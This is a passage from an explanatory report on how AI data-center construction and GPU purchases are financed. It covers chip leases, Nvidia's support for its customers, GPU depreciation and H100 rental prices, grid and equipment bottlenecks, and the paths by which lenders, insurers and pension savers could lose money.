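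The comparison is imperfect because the two loans involve different customers, and lenders may have become more cautious about CoreWeave in general. The December loan's higher margin suggests they have, although the market also changed between August and December.

### Leasing chips

A company can lease chips instead of buying them. An outside entity borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to the company, and the rent repays the lenders. The company spends less cash at the start but owes the rent even if it no longer needs the chips.

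SpaceX has agreed to the largest such lease, for up to $51.3 billion, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX puts in the first 15 percent of the money, and the lenders rely on its credit. The deal seems to have grown out of one that *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) described in October, citing the Financial Times. SpaceX was then in early talks to borrow about $40 billion for Nvidia chips, mostly from investors led by the investment firm Apollo, and expected to finish in 2027.

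Interest rates on such deals depend mostly on who promises to pay. Financing based on Meta's contract cost about 7 percent in 2026, and SpaceX's lease cost 8.28 percent. The developer Fermi paid 12.3 to 16.9 percent for loans secured by turbines and other equipment. This suggests lenders don't yet trust equipment much as collateral without a strong company promising to pay.

### Should the chipmaker help its customers pay?

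Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs in these deals, helps some of its customers raise money. It bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in 2026. It also has a $500 billion financing platform with six named partners, although it's unclear how much of that money is firmly committed. A company called ZanKore hopes to borrow $3.1 billion with the help of an Nvidia contract covering computing capacity that ZanKore can't sell. The two companies are still negotiating the terms.

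Critics object that Nvidia is funding its own sales. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a customer and that customer spends the money on Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports a sale that might not have happened otherwise, which makes demand look stronger than it is. If the customer fails, Nvidia loses its investment as well as future orders. In October, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asked how many of these indebted companies the market and Nvidia could support.

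Nvidia's profit margin makes such support tempting. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that covering the part of the purchase that lenders won't finance would take about 13 percent of Nvidia's margin if they finance 90 percent of the chips, or 33 percent if they finance 75 percent. These figures imply that Nvidia keeps roughly 75 cents of each dollar of sales before overheads. Even if it covered 25 cents of each dollar and never got the money back, it would still make a profit on the chips. Nvidia's willingness to support a customer is therefore weaker evidence that the customer is creditworthy than a bank's willingness to lend to it.

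Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the chips are durable, productive assets in high demand from renters. If he is right, Nvidia is helping customers buy something that pays for itself, much as a carmaker's finance arm does when it lends to a taxi company. In October, he said that CoreWeave's "cost of capital is actually decreasing". CoreWeave's new loans do cost less than its oldest ones, some of which cost 13 percentage points over SOFR, but its borrowing costs have not fallen within 2026.

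The objection is weak for CoreWeave because Nvidia's $2 billion was about 6 percent of the $32.4 billion that CoreWeave got from additional debt, prepayments and private share sales in the first nine months of 2026. Outside lenders and customers supplied most of the rest, unless Nvidia also provided much of CoreWeave's $6.9 billion of supplier credit. In late October, after CoreWeave's bonds fell again, analysts still thought neoclouds had other ways to raise money (Burns, 2026, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*).

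The objection is stronger for a company like ZanKore. If lenders will finance its chips only because Nvidia promises to pay for unsold capacity, they are relying on Nvidia, and the loan doesn't show that anyone else wants the computing power.

### How long do GPUs stay valuable?

Technology companies generally depreciate servers over five or six years, according to IntuitionLabs. If a company buys $12 billion of servers, it deducts $2 billion a year from its profit over six years, or $3 billion a year over four. The total is the same, but the six-year schedule makes early profits look higher.

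In January 2025, Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own estimate in the same quarter. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the industry has understated depreciation by about $176 billion, according to Hashrate Index.

How quickly the chips are depreciated doesn't affect cash flow or EBITDA, so it matters to lenders mainly as a guess about what the chips will be worth. But where a loan agreement limits debt to a share of the chips' depreciated cost, slower depreciation can let the borrower owe more for longer.

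Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that a chip may be competitive for the most advanced work for only one or two years. Nvidia replies that older chips then move on to easier work, such as running finished models. Kshirsagar doubts there are enough buyers for them. Nvidia releases much better chips every year or so, and a data center with limited power can earn more by using it for newer ones. As evidence, he points to rents for the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, which fell from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025.

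Since then, rents have gone up.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contracts |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | cloud rental |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | neocloud transactions |

The first two figures are from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the third is from the data firm Ornn, as cited in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), and the last is from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These figures measure different things, so the drop in October may not be real. Advertised prices that month were higher, at $3.53. H100 rents were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

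The oldest H100s are now four years old, the age at which companies usually replace chips used for the most advanced work, yet they rent for more per hour than they did a year ago. SemiAnalysis, which also helps arrange GPU rentals, found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they agreed to two or three years earlier. Some renewals last until 2028, when the first H100s will be six years old. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* suggests that demand for older chips could last partly because anyone can rent them at low cost to run open-weight models, which are free to download.

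This is good evidence against a useful life of only two or three years, but it doesn't prove that today's chips will last six. New chips are scarce, and expensive memory has raised the price of new servers, so customers may be renting H100s because they can't get anything better. Rents could fall quickly once supply improves. Even at $2.74 an hour, an H100 earns about two thirds less than it did at the peak, so a lender who had relied on peak rents would have greatly overestimated its income.

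In the January text on BeBeez, Moody's said that experienced GPU cloud companies were increasingly able to use chips beyond their first life cycle. It said that proof that chips stay useful longer could give their owners access to longer loans and more kinds of lenders. For example, an insurer that wants seven years of steady income has little reason to finance a chip that might be obsolete in four years.

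DDTL 5.5 is an early sign that this is happening, since its lenders accepted about two years without contracted income in return for a higher rate. They will start to find out around 2029 whether customers still want the chips, and the loan is not due until September 2031.

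## What could slow construction even if the money is there?

A GPU earns nothing until it is in a finished building with electricity, so almost everyone who lends to this industry depends on construction. Moody's says data centers need trillions of dollars, but investors can supply that money only if developers can connect their sites to power, get equipment and obtain permission to build.

If an obstacle stops a project, total spending falls unless the company builds elsewhere. A delay moves spending to a later year, and a shortage can increase spending by raising prices.

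Because the forecast ends in 2030, delays can push much of the spending outside it. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus costs $42 billion, the average in McKinsey's estimate. The buildings account for $13 billion, and most of the remaining $29 billion is for servers, which the tenant installs last. If the campus is due to open in 2029 but gets power two years late, most of the spending on servers could fall after 2030.

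| | Power on time | Power two years late |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | $13 billion by 2029 | $13 billion by 2029 |
| Servers and other equipment | $29 billion in 2029 | $29 billion in 2031 |
| Spending by the end of 2030 | $42 billion | $13 billion |

Nobody has cancelled anything, but more than two thirds of the money has moved outside the forecast period.

### What the IEA expected in November

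The International Energy Agency (IEA) published its *World Energy Outlook 2026* in November. It expects data centers to use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about twice the 2025 level, but only 6 percent more than the agency projected in its 2025 base case. Moody's raised its forecast of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending by 60 percent over a shorter period.

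In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides from June, Kauf (2026) says the agency kept its outlook to 2030 close to the earlier one because shortages in energy and technology supply chains limit near-term growth. Extra money can't quickly buy more power lines, so part of it goes toward higher prices or equipment that will start running later.

The agency still expects investors to put about $4 trillion into data centers by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025, according to 东方财富网. If the $4 trillion covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $800 billion a year and is a third more than Moody's minimum. The forecast is good evidence that physical limits alone won't keep the total below $3 trillion, because the agency has allowed for those limits in its electricity projections.

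The IEA's $4 trillion estimate may be too low. If data center spending is $1 trillion in 2026, as Dell'Oro expects, and the same in 2027, only $2 trillion remains for 2028 through 2030. Annual spending would have to fall by a third to stay within the estimate, unless the IEA counts fewer kinds of spending than Dell'Oro.

### Waiting for the grid

A data center takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or a new substation takes roughly twice as long (O'Sullivan, *Data centers and AI*, 2026). A developer that orders both on the same day could therefore have an empty building for two or three years. Moody's also found that the wait for a grid connection is often longer than construction.

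The need for so much power could slow construction. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA counted 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts. That is about as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. The average site needs more than 500 megawatts, which a utility usually can't supply from an existing substation's spare capacity.

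In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak, so not all of them will get built. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what the grid can support.

The queue of projects applying to utilities for power can overstate how much construction is at risk, because a developer that doesn't know which utility will be quickest may apply to several and build only once. Some regulators now try to remove weak applications. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes rules that require projects to reach a minimum stage of development, or to commit money, before they can move forward in the queue. These rules can shorten the queue without reducing what developers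 eventually build.

The queues also contain much more than data centers. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in them worldwide. That is about 20 times the 120 gigawatts of data center capacity the agency expects to be added globally by the end of the decade. The agency thinks grid upgrades and flexible connections could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of the queued projects to connect.

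With a flexible connection, the customer agrees to use less power when the grid is busiest. Utilities build grids for a few hours of peak demand, so they often have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that had to shut down for 100 hours a year would lose about 1 percent of its operating time, which is far better than waiting two years for a full connection. It could instead run its own generators during those hours.

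Grid limits mainly delay spending. If a fifth of the 120 gigawatts opened after 2030 instead of before, and each gigawatt followed the pattern in the table, about $700 billion would move out of the forecast period. That would reduce the total suggested by current spending from $5 trillion to $4.3 trillion.

A shortage of power can also increase spending on chips, because a company with a small grid connection has more reason to replace old GPUs early with more efficient ones.

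### Generating power on site

Developers can avoid some of the wait by building their own power plants. These plants are "behind the meter", meaning their electricity reaches the data center without passing through the utility's meter. Most developers choose gas. BloombergNEF found that renewables have played an extremely limited role in on-site power because they need more land and, unlike gas plants, can't produce electricity on demand.

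A data center connected to the grid can draw on hundreds of power plants, so it hardly matters if one breaks down. A campus that relies on its own turbines needs spares. A one-gigawatt campus with 100-megawatt turbines needs ten running, plus one to cover maintenance and another in case of a breakdown. At an assumed $2,000 per kilowatt, the plant would cost $2.4 billion, including $400 million for the two spares.

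That adds little to the cost of a $42 billion campus. The buildings alone would earn about $1.9 billion a year in rent at $160 per kilowatt a month, so a two-year wait for the grid would postpone $3.8 billion of rent. A plant can be worth building even if the campus needs it for only a few years, although the owner also has to buy gas and may later pay for a grid connection.

In June, Kauf counted 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for US data centers, including some that developers had only proposed. The IEA says most such projects are at an early stage. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. At $2,000 per kilowatt, this would cost $30 billion to $54 billion, less than 2 percent of Moody's $3 trillion. But on-site power also allows much larger spending on buildings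 and servers that would otherwise have to wait.

The main objection is environmental. BloombergNEF estimates that if developers built and ran every gas plant announced for a US data center site, the added emissions would equal 10 percent of those from the US power sector in 2025. On-site plants emit more per unit of electricity than the grids around them. Many are supposed to be temporary, but once an owner has paid for a plant, it may be cheaper to keep using it. The IEA expects data centers' carbon dioxide emissions worldwide to rise by 70 percent by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

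### Shortages of equipment and workers

Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by building a power plant on site, but then they have to wait for turbines. Orders for data center gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, according to Eco-Business. The wait directly affects Moody's $3 trillion forecast, because Moody's assumes that new gas turbines will meet half of the added power needs.

Kauf's slides place the main bottlenecks on a timeline that extends to six years. Besides gas turbines, grid connections and new transmission lines, they include:

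- transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that the data center can use it
- memory chips
- advanced packaging, the process that joins a GPU and its memory into one unit

In January, Moody's also named cooling equipment, copper, rare earth metals and skilled labor as possible constraints. It said mining companies and equipment makers were expanding only cautiously. A new factory or mine needs customers for many years after it opens, and its owner can't be sure the boom will last that long. Memory makers have the same problem with their new plants.

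One missing part can hold up an entire campus. If a campus has $29 billion of servers with a useful life of four years and its transformers arrive a year late, the servers sit idle and lose about $7 billion of their value. A large company can send the servers to another site, but a developer or neocloud with only one campus can't. Companies protect themselves by ordering key parts early, which brings spending forward and worsens the shortage for everyone else.

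Contractors have had crews work double shifts to save time, but Moody's still expected many data centers with rapid schedules to open late. It also expected more breakdowns and other operating problems, partly because many newer operators have little experience.

Tenants pay much of these costs through higher rents. According to BeBeez, rents on large leases in northern Virginia rose by 34 to 44 percent between 2023 and 2025, partly because of strong demand. Construction Dive noted that Moody's didn't forecast lower demand despite these costs.

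Equipment shortages, unlike grid delays, have so far increased spending more than they have postponed it. Moody's forecast that six companies would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 and predicted that shortages of chips and power would make data centers slower and more expensive to build that year, according to 观点网. Moody's evidently doesn't expect delays to reduce spending, but part of the $1 trillion will go toward higher prices instead of more computing.

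### Bills, water and local permission

Moody's reported in January that local opposition to data centers had grown in some markets because of their electricity and water use and their effect on utility bills. It didn't say how many projects opponents had blocked or delayed. One decision can matter a great deal. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, Oracle sent its force majeure notice after the state's land commissioner rejected part of the plans.

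Developers can't easily avoid local opposition by building in remote areas, though Moody's lists its absence as one attraction of such sites. According to Kauf, 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. Residents 65 kilometers away won't hear the cooling fans, but they may share the data center's grid and water supply.

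Whether a data center raises other customers' bills depends on how much new equipment the grid needs to serve it. Suppose a local grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 TWh. A new data center would use another 2 TWh. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Annual grid cost | Electricity delivered | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
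| Grid needs small upgrades | $1.1 billion | 12 TWh | 9.2 cents |
| Grid needs large upgrades | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents |
| Large upgrades, but the data center never opens | $1.4 billion | 10 TWh | 14.0 cents |

In the second row, everyone's costs fall because the data center helps pay for lines that already exist. The last row shows why many utilities want deposits and take-or-pay contracts before they build.

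Kauf compared changes in electricity demand and retail prices between 2019 and 2024 in US states, the European Union and parts of Asia, and concluded that growing demand doesn't necessarily raise prices. This weakens the claim that data centers always make electricity more expensive. But the comparison ends before most of the largest AI campuses open, and a statewide average can hide a large increase in one utility's area, so residents have good reason to ask who will pay for the upgrades.

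Water is a more local problem. Moody's warned that water scarcity and limited grid capacity threaten project schedules in Santiago, Chile, and Querétaro, Mexico, even though Latin America has abundant renewable energy.

Supporters of data centers point to tax revenue and jobs. Construction Dive ranks data centers among the strongest drivers of US construction other than housing, but much of that work ends when the campus opens. Governments competing for projects can also give away part of the tax revenue. Moody's noted that Latin American governments were offering hyperscalers tax breaks and faster permits through programs such as Brazil's ReData and Chile's National Data Center Plan.

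Some US rules have also become more favorable. In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered PJM, which runs the grid in northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States, to write clear rules for data centers located beside power plants. Moody's expected this to encourage investment by independent power producers. It also mentioned President Trump's executive order against separate state AI laws, but that order covers AI regulation rather than construction permits.

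Local refusals of permits probably affect where companies build more than how much they spend. A hyperscaler can choose another county or country, though this causes some delay. Only widespread restrictions would greatly reduce total spending worldwide.

### Europe's largest markets and Texas

In Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, developers face limited power, strict planning rules and a shortage of land. They planned to deliver about 650 megawatts in the five cities in 2025, nearly three quarters of the European total. Moody's expected 500 megawatts in 2026, almost a quarter less, while worldwide demand was rising quickly.

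Some of the investment has moved elsewhere in Europe. Moody's said developers were expanding in Sweden, Norway, Iceland, Spain, Portugal and Italy. But grid problems can develop there too, and the IEA's list of overloaded markets already includes two other Nordic countries, Denmark and Finland.

A single one-gigawatt campus in Texas would add as much capacity as all five European cities together add in two years. Texas has more land, and developers can build gas plants near the Permian Basin, one of the country's main gas-producing areas. Moody's thought the campuses planned in remote parts of Texas and the Midwest could eventually be larger than some of the main US markets.

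Texas is short of grid capacity too. It has introduced Batch Zero, a process for studying connection requests in groups. This should save time, because when a utility studies requests one by one, a project that drops out can force it to redo the studies for those behind it. By November, though, BloombergNEF had found no evidence that Batch Zero was helping.

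## How could lenders lose money, and how likely is it?

A lender loses money when a borrower stops paying and the property, chips or guarantees backing the loan are worth less than the debt. With data centers, this could happen if construction finishes late, the tenant or the AI company behind it can't pay, the lease ends before the debt is due, or nobody will refinance the loan when it falls due.

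Small losses on individual deals are likely, and banks are already offering some loans at a discount. Widespread losses would probably require either the failure of a tenant as large as Oracle or a long period in which lenders refuse to make new loans.

### Late completion

If a utility or contractor is late, the borrower collects no rent but still owes interest. It first uses the money set aside for delays, then asks its owner for more. If the owner refuses, the borrower defaults and the lenders are left with an unfinished building. A long delay may also let the tenant cancel the lease.

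The owner's stake is the lenders' main protection. In the earlier example of a 100-megawatt data center, the owner borrowed $1.04 billion at 6 percent and put in $260 million. Once the owner has drawn the whole loan, each year of delay costs it about $62 million in interest. That interest would take about four years to add up to the owner's stake, so the owner would normally keep paying rather than give up the site.

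At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, the owner, Blue Owl, has a smaller stake relative to the debt. Interest on the $18 billion of debt at the same rate would be about $1.1 billion a year, which would add up to Blue Owl's $3 billion stake in less than three years. The lenders rely on Oracle, which reportedly pays the debt costs during a delay. Oracle has said its force majeure notice doesn't mean it is leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

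*Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes further research that Moody's Ratings published on 27 October 2026. Besides construction and power, Moody's named two later causes of delay: commissioning (testing the equipment before use) and tenants that aren't ready to move in. A finished building may still have no power or paying users, so Moody's wants analysts to check whether a data center is operating and generating cash.

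Delays are very likely, but most should cost owners and tenants more than lenders. Lenders face the most risk when a weak developer has no backing from a strong company until the building opens. In Hubbard, Texas, for example, Google's guarantee starts only at completion.

### A tenant that can't pay

When a tenant fails, the rent stops and the borrower makes its loan payments from its cash reserve. If the reserve runs out, the lenders can take over the building and look for another tenant.

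In the 100-megawatt example, the first tenant pays $160 per kilowatt a month. The loan payment is $107 million a year, which a rent of $89 would cover:

$107 million ÷ (100,000 kilowatts × 12 months) ≈ $89

A new tenant could therefore pay up to 44 percent less than the first and the rent would still cover the debt, not counting the owner's running costs. This protects lenders well against an isolated failure, provided the new tenant arrives before the reserve runs out. It protects them much less if the same failure empties many buildings at once and drives down rents.

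### OpenAI as a shared risk

OpenAI could cause such a failure. In January, Moody's called OpenAI's growing presence a credit risk, even where another company signs the lease. OpenAI's largest known commitment is to Oracle. According to Dubitsky, OpenAI's share of Oracle's contracted future revenue had fallen from around half to about 45 percent by November, or about $300 billion of $664 billion. The share fell mainly because Oracle's total grew.

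If OpenAI pays Oracle $300 billion over five years, it will owe $60 billion a year, about twice Oracle's recent EBITDA. OpenAI would have to get that money from customers or investors, in addition to what it needs for its other costs.

董 reports in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* that SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, had to reduce a loan secured by its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders couldn't agree on a reasonable value for OpenAI, a private company. 董 also reports that OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to 2027. A listing would let OpenAI raise money without borrowing and give lenders a public share price to check.

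If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would lose the revenue but still owe rent on the data centers it had leased for OpenAI. S&P Global Ratings warned in July that Oracle would be left with a lot of idle capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use more of any spare capacity for their own services and have larger financial reserves, but S&P thinks an OpenAI collapse would seriously damage their balance sheets too.

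If S&P downgraded Oracle again, its rating would fall below investment grade. 董 points out that some institutions would then have to sell Oracle's bonds. This would make new borrowing more expensive just when Oracle needed it. Meanwhile, the developers' lenders would start to doubt that Oracle could pay its rent. If a bank had several loans that depended on Oracle, they would all become riskier at once.

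Shared risk of this kind can leave the average loss unchanged and still make the worst outcome far worse. Suppose a bank makes 20 loans of $100 million, each with a 5 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss if that happens. (The figures are invented.)

| | 20 unrelated tenants | All 20 depend on one tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected loss | $40 million | $40 million |
| Chance of losing $160 million or more | less than 2 percent | 5 percent |
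| Chance of losing $800 million | practically zero | 5 percent |

On 24 September, when news of Oracle's force majeure notice came out, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose even though nobody had missed a payment. Investors also demanded higher margins on notes for data centers that Oracle was due to rent, though the margins had fallen part of the way back by the evening, Peck reported.

At mid-November's price of about 3 percent a year, credit default swaps also give a rough estimate of how likely Oracle is to default. If investors expect to recover 40 percent after a default, which is a common assumption, they would lose 60 percent. The yearly chance of default p is then:

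p × 60% ≈ 3%, so p ≈ 5%

Over five years, the chance is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. A year earlier, the same calculation would have given less than 5 percent. The true chance is probably well below 23 percent, because sellers of this insurance want extra pay for taking the risk, and banks buying it to protect their Oracle loans can push up the price. But even half that would be high for a company with an investment-grade rating.

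Peck also reported that Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. This low price is weaker evidence of trouble, because the price of a 30-year bond falls steeply when interest rates rise across the market.

### Deals that go in a circle

Besides their ties to OpenAI, these companies are linked because suppliers such as Nvidia fund their own customers. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, reviewed 14 such transactions since 2023 for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They found about $300 billion of equity investments and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

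These deals therefore involved about 46 cents of debt for each dollar of promised revenue. If the AI companies could afford only half of what they had promised to buy, their suppliers would lose $700 billion of expected sales. The value of the suppliers' investments would fall at the same time, and there would be less income to repay the $650 billion of debt.

### A lease that ends before the debt

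Critics of the boom argue that companies are building more data centers than anyone will need. Moody's replies that hyperscalers have already leased most of the new capacity.

Pre-leasing protects lenders for the years that a lease covers, but low vacancy today is weak evidence against overbuilding. A pre-lease shows only that a technology company expects to need the building. If several hyperscalers have overestimated demand in the same way, the buildings will all have tenants but the servers inside will be underused. The hyperscalers' profits will fall first, and landlords and lenders will find out when the leases come up for renewal.

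The companies' customers provide better evidence. In S&P Global's February podcast *Credit Risks of The Current AI Data Center Infrastructure Investment Boom* (2026), S&P's Pierre Georges discussed signs of a coming slowdown, including changes in how many businesses adopt AI and how much AI companies earn from it. According to EconoTimes, S&P has since added another risk, the falling price of tokens, which are the units of text AI companies usually charge for. Cheaper tokens may attract far more use, but lenders benefit only if total revenue grows.

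Revenue could also arrive later than the technology. According to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), AI agents that carry out long tasks use many more tokens, which could make them too expensive for widespread use, and businesses may take time to trust even a capable system.

For now, there is little sign of a glut. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips were still rising in November, which would be surprising if companies had far more computing power than they could use.

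Timing is a separate problem from overbuilding. John Medina of Moody's expects the capacity to be needed "at some point in the next 10 years or so", but he said the timing is hard to predict. He gave the example of ChatGPT, which went from not existing to using a lot of computing power in about three years, according to Insurance Journal.

Suppose a borrower must repay the full $1.04 billion principal of a loan after five years. If the tenant signed for 15 years, it must keep paying rent whether or not it needs the space, so the borrower should be able to refinance. If the tenant signed for only five years and leaves, and demand doesn't return until the ninth year, the building stands empty for four years.

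Even if the lender then sells the building for the full $1.04 billion, it has waited four years without interest. At 6 percent, the money is worth less by the time it arrives:

$1.04 billion ÷ 1.06^4 ≈ $824 million

The lender has lost about 21 percent of the loan's value in the fifth year, before paying for upkeep, security and property taxes. This can happen even if Medina is right about demand.

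Waiting may also make the building less valuable. The Bank of England warned that AI data centers can quickly become outdated if they can't support the latest chips, while most AI debt so far has a term of more than ten years. A building designed for today's servers might need new cooling and electrical equipment before anyone would rent it in 2035.

This kind of loss would mostly occur in the 2030s. A 15-year lease that starts in 2027 ends in 2042, and the first four-year term at Meta's Hyperion campus lasts until about 2033 and is backed by a guarantee. Loans secured by chips will face this risk sooner, since the contracts behind one of CoreWeave's 2026 loans expire around 2029.

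### A loan that nobody will replace

A borrower with a full building and a tenant that pays on time can still default if it can't repay or refinance the whole loan when it comes due.

In its October research, Moody's identified 2027 to 2029 as the difficult period because a large volume of loans across many industries falls due then. Data center owners will have to compete for money with other companies that need to refinance and with new data centers. Two days later, Michael Arougheti, chief executive of the investment firm Ares Management, estimated that AI would need more than $5 trillion of capital through 2030, including about $2 trillion for data center buildings and their power supply. He expects more of the financing to come from private credit and leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt).

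Ares, Blue Owl and Blackstone, three of the largest data center investors, responded to such concerns by pointing to their leases, according to EconoTimes's summary of a Reuters story.

| Firm | First lease term | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl | generally 15 to 20 years | rent rises every year |
| Ares | 12 to 15 years | rent linked to inflation; tenant can't terminate |
| Blackstone | 15 to 20 years for most of its portfolio | 96 percent of counterparties rated investment grade |

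The 100-megawatt example shows how much a long lease helps. If the loan falls due after three years of rent, the lease still has 12 years left and the borrower owes $898 million, or the original $1.04 billion if it has paid only interest. The table shows how many times the $192 million of rent would cover the payments on a new 12-year loan.

| New interest rate | $898 million owed | $1.04 billion owed |
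|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 9.5 percent | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 12 percent | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The rent still covers the debt payments in every case, so the three firms are largely right about a finished building with a strong tenant. Higher interest would reduce the owner's profit long before it caused the lender a loss. A cautious lender would still refuse a ratio of 1.1 and lend less.

Their reply is weaker for buildings that are behind schedule, because the owner has no rent to show a new lender. It is also weaker for buildings whose tenants' finances have become much weaker since they signed, and for those that haven't been built yet. Blue Owl has about 21 gigawatts of projects in its pipeline, on top of the nearly 14 gigawatts it owns or leases, so much of its future borrowing will be for unbuilt sites.

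Blackstone's figures also don't show how creditworthy its weakest tenants are. Its counterparties have an average stock market value of $2.5 trillion, but a few giants can greatly raise an average. "Investment grade" covers both Microsoft, which has the top rating, and Oracle, which is near the bottom of the investment-grade range.

The lease can't help if the new lenders have run short of money. In 2026, Blue Owl, Ares, Blackstone, Apollo and KKR all limited withdrawals from private credit funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. The withdrawals leave less money for refinancing, but they aren't evidence of trouble in data centers, because these funds lend to many kinds of companies.

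S&P expects credit to remain available in 2027, but with central banks' rates and long-term bond yields still higher than in the past 15 years, EconoTimes reported in December. New loans are therefore likely to be expensive. Strong companies face only a remote risk of being unable to borrow at all, but for neoclouds that risk is real.

### What has gone wrong so far?

The discount on Project Jupiter's loan, Oracle's force majeure notice and CoreWeave's halt to unsecured borrowing were all signs of trouble in 2026, but none was a default.

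A lender can lose money without a default, though. If a bank sells a $25 million piece of a loan at 85 cents on the dollar, it loses $3.75 million immediately, even if Oracle later pays all its rent.

Investors have also become choosier. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that in November the Bank of England found that margins had widened for AI borrowers with lower credit ratings. This is healthy for the market as a whole because it makes weak projects harder to finance, but it is bad for borrowers that were relying on cheap refinancing.

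### Who would bear the losses?

The owner loses money first, and which lenders lose next depends on when the trouble starts. Banks hold most of the risk during construction, while bondholders, insurers and private credit funds take on more of it once the data center opens.

At the start of 2026, the amounts lent for data centers were small compared with the markets they came from. That is changing quickly, according to figures collected by the Bank of England.

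| Market | AI's share of outstanding debt, end of 2025 | AI's share of new financing |
|---|---|---|
| US dollar investment-grade bonds (five hyperscalers) | 3 percent | over 15 percent, January to early May 2026 |
| US high-yield bonds, rated below investment grade | 1 percent | 41 percent in the first half of 2026, excluding refinancing |
| Private credit (OECD estimate) | not given | 34 percent in 2025, up from 9 percent in 2024 |

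High-yield bonds are the most worrying category. If 41 percent of new borrowing comes from one industry, funds that buy these bonds will soon depend on that industry much more than their investors may realize.

Pension savers are exposed mainly through shares. If a saver had 40 percent of their pension in US investment-grade bonds at the end of 2025, hyperscalers' bonds would have made up 1.2 percent of the pension, and a 20 percent fall in the price of those bonds would have reduced the pension by 0.24 percent. By June 2026, AI companies accounted for about half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. If the index fell by 45 percent, a saver with half of their pension in it would lose more than 22 percent of their pension.

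A life insurer's own capital absorbs losses before policyholders' money does. Investors in a private credit fund have no such protection, and they may also have to wait to withdraw what is left.

Banks have a less visible exposure because they lend to private credit funds. A bank might sell its data center loans to a fund and then give that fund a credit line. If the loans go bad, the fund's investors take the first losses, but the bank could still lose money or have to take back the loans it sold.

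### Could the losses spread?

The Bank of England tested a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits. In that scenario, US shares fall by 45 percent over six quarters, and companies' borrowing margins rise by 3.5 percentage points. UK economic output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Tighter credit causes about half of that fall, and lower share prices cause about 36 percent.

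UK banks had already passed stress tests with economic effects at least that severe. This is reassuring about the economy as a whole, but less so about a particular bank with several loans that depend on Oracle. The scenario also assumed that the markets for US and UK government debt kept working.

That assumption matters because governments are also counting on AI to raise economic growth, which would make public debt easier to bear. If investors stopped expecting that growth, they might demand higher interest from governments as well as technology companies. A data center owner would then pay a larger margin on top of a higher base rate.

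The Bank of England was more worried by November, when its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said stress in one area was becoming more likely to reach others. The Bank put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

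The $4 trillion is a total of obligations, including leases, purchase orders, guarantees and backup credit lines, not an estimate of losses. Moody's found a similar amount for the middle of the year, when the five companies had $770 billion of adjusted debt and $2.8 trillion of other obligations, or about $3.6 trillion in total.

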